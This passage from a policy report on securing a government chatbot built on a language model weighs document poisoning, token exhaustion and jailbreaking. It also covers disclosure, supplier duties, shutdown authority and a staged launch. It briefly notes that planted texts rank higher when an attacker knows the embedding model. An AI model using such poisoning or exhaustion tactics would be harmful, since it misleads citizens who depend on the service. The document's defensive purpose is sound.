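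NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI. The catalogue includes a general control for denial of service, but chatbot operators need more specific guidance on documents and token budgets. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed a chatbot version as planned but did not list a draft. (The project was called COSAiS until an executive order directed agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence".) The outline that NIST (2026) released in January covers predictive AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* includes software for credit decisions in that category.

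An official can therefore treat compliance as a minimum. The assurance case still has to cover poisoning and exhaustion by name.

### What GOV.UK Chat's record discloses

The risk section of GOV.UK Chat's October 2025 transparency record covers only jailbreaking and inaccurate answers, but the Government Digital Service may still have tested for poisoning and exhaustion. Besides the IT health check, the record lists a data protection impact assessment and a Secure by Design review, both completed in September 2025. Secure by Design requires threat modelling, which could have covered stolen publishing accounts and heavy traffic. Only officials with access to the reports can check this, which excludes a council that wants to copy the design.

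The record publishes the exact model and embedding model, the size of the index and how the system splits pages. Some of this could help an attacker, since planted texts ranked far higher in one small experiment when the attacker had the right embedding model. The record gives outsiders much less evidence about how well the service resists attack.

There are good reasons to publish more. Researchers have already described these attacks in detail, so disclosing that a team tested for them tells attackers little. Other public bodies could learn from the results, and outside experts could point out a threat the team missed. The ETSI standard also requires operators to tell users about AI security threats that developers cannot resolve.

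Some details would mainly help attackers. If Ardenshire published its daily spending limit, anyone could calculate how many questions would force the chatbot to switch to search. Canary questions, filter thresholds and unfixed weaknesses should also stay private. Publishing even a success rate can be risky, because an attacker who sees it might decide that an attempt is worthwhile.

Ardenshire can publish the threats it tested, the number of independent trials, the date, the versions, and the results for weaknesses it has fixed. The signing official and the independent reviewer should see everything else. The published version should also list the threats nobody has tested, so that readers do not assume the chatbot withstands them.

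### Who is responsible for what

| Party | Example from GOV.UK Chat | Responsible for | What to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The department that owns a page | Whether the page is true and who can edit it | A named owner for each high-harm page, and same-day corrections |
| Service owner | GDS | The launch decision, the document store, spending limits and telling users about errors | Who can stop the service and who can restart it |
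| Model supplier | Anthropic | How the model behaves and its known weaknesses | Notice of changes, time to retest, and prompt warning of new attacks |
| Host | Amazon | Computing capacity, quotas and usage data | Guaranteed quota on busy dates, permission for load tests, and a call before suspending the account |

The service owner can buy help with its tasks but should make the launch decision itself. The UK Government's *Secure by Design Principles* require senior risk owners who stay accountable throughout a service's life.

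A fixed model version makes changes easier to manage. GOV.UK Chat's record lists a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4, so the team could test a replacement before switching, as long as the host still offered the old version. If a round of tests and fixes takes six weeks, 30 days' notice of a model change is too short, and Ardenshire should ask for 90. The ETSI standard recommends that developers offer previews and separate versions, and requires operators to tell users before a model changes. The contract should also cover changes to the host's own filters and how it counts tokens.

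Standard contract terms may not include any of this. The British government has model security schedules, but the buyer has to decide whether Secure by Design applies to the contract. In the US, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to add contract terms on unbiased output from language models, which is separate from resistance to attack. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that further AI terms from the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, were due to take effect on 19 October 2026. A buyer should compare these terms with the table above and add whatever is missing.

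One duty officer at the service owner should be able to switch users from the chatbot to search at any hour without asking permission. Restarting the chatbot should take two people, one of whom has checked that the cause is gone. Publishers need a quick way to have a suspect page removed from the index, but they do not need the power to stop the whole service.

### Launching in stages or waiting

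GDS tested GOV.UK Chat with a limited group before opening it to all app users. Launching in stages limits how many people a mistake can affect, and lets the team measure the actual cost of answering questions and check whether staff respond to alerts. It reveals little about how attackers will behave, because they gain more by waiting until the service has many users. A first month without incidents therefore doesn't replace testing with planted documents.

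Under Vought's memo, pilots of limited scale and duration can be exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. An agency should run the tests anyway, because someone who misses a deadline during a pilot loses as much money as someone who misses it after launch.

Delay also harms people. Some cannot wait on the phone during working hours, and others cannot find or understand the right page. Let $B$ be the loss that a launch would prevent over a given period and $H$ the loss from one successful attack. If at most one attack succeeds in that period, launching does more good than harm while the chance of a successful attack is below

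$$p^* = \frac{B}{H}.$$

If $H$ is £60,000, as estimated earlier, and the chatbot helps two people a day to claim £300 each that they would otherwise have missed, it prevents a loss of £6,000 over ten days, and $p^*$ is 10%. If it helps twenty people a day, the benefit equals the loss from an attack, so gains and losses would balance if an attack were certain. The agency can estimate how many people the chatbot would help from abandoned calls and late applications. From the benefit, it should subtract the harm from the chatbot's ordinary mistakes, which could be greater than the harm from attacks.

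The calculation gives all losses equal weight, but the people who rely most on the chatbot may be the least able to check its answers. Waiting makes more sense if a specific test has failed, if nobody is available to respond to alerts, or if staff cannot switch the service off quickly. A decision to delay should specify the test or staffing change that would end the delay.

Ardenshire can stage the launch by topic as well as by group. Library staff, shelter workers and the call centre could start using the chatbot on 15 December, since they know the rules well enough to spot many errors. On 4 January it could open to the public for everything except the hardship grant. Questions about the grant would get an answer that editors had approved word for word, or search results if no approved answer fitted. This would also reduce model charges during the busiest ten days.

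The chatbot should open to the public in January only if every edit to the eligibility pages requires approval and weekend cover is in place. It could start writing its own answers about the grant after applications close on 14 January, if a larger detection test supports the 80% claim. If the agency has not met the conditions for opening by 4 January, advisers can keep using the chatbot while the public continues with search and the helpline.
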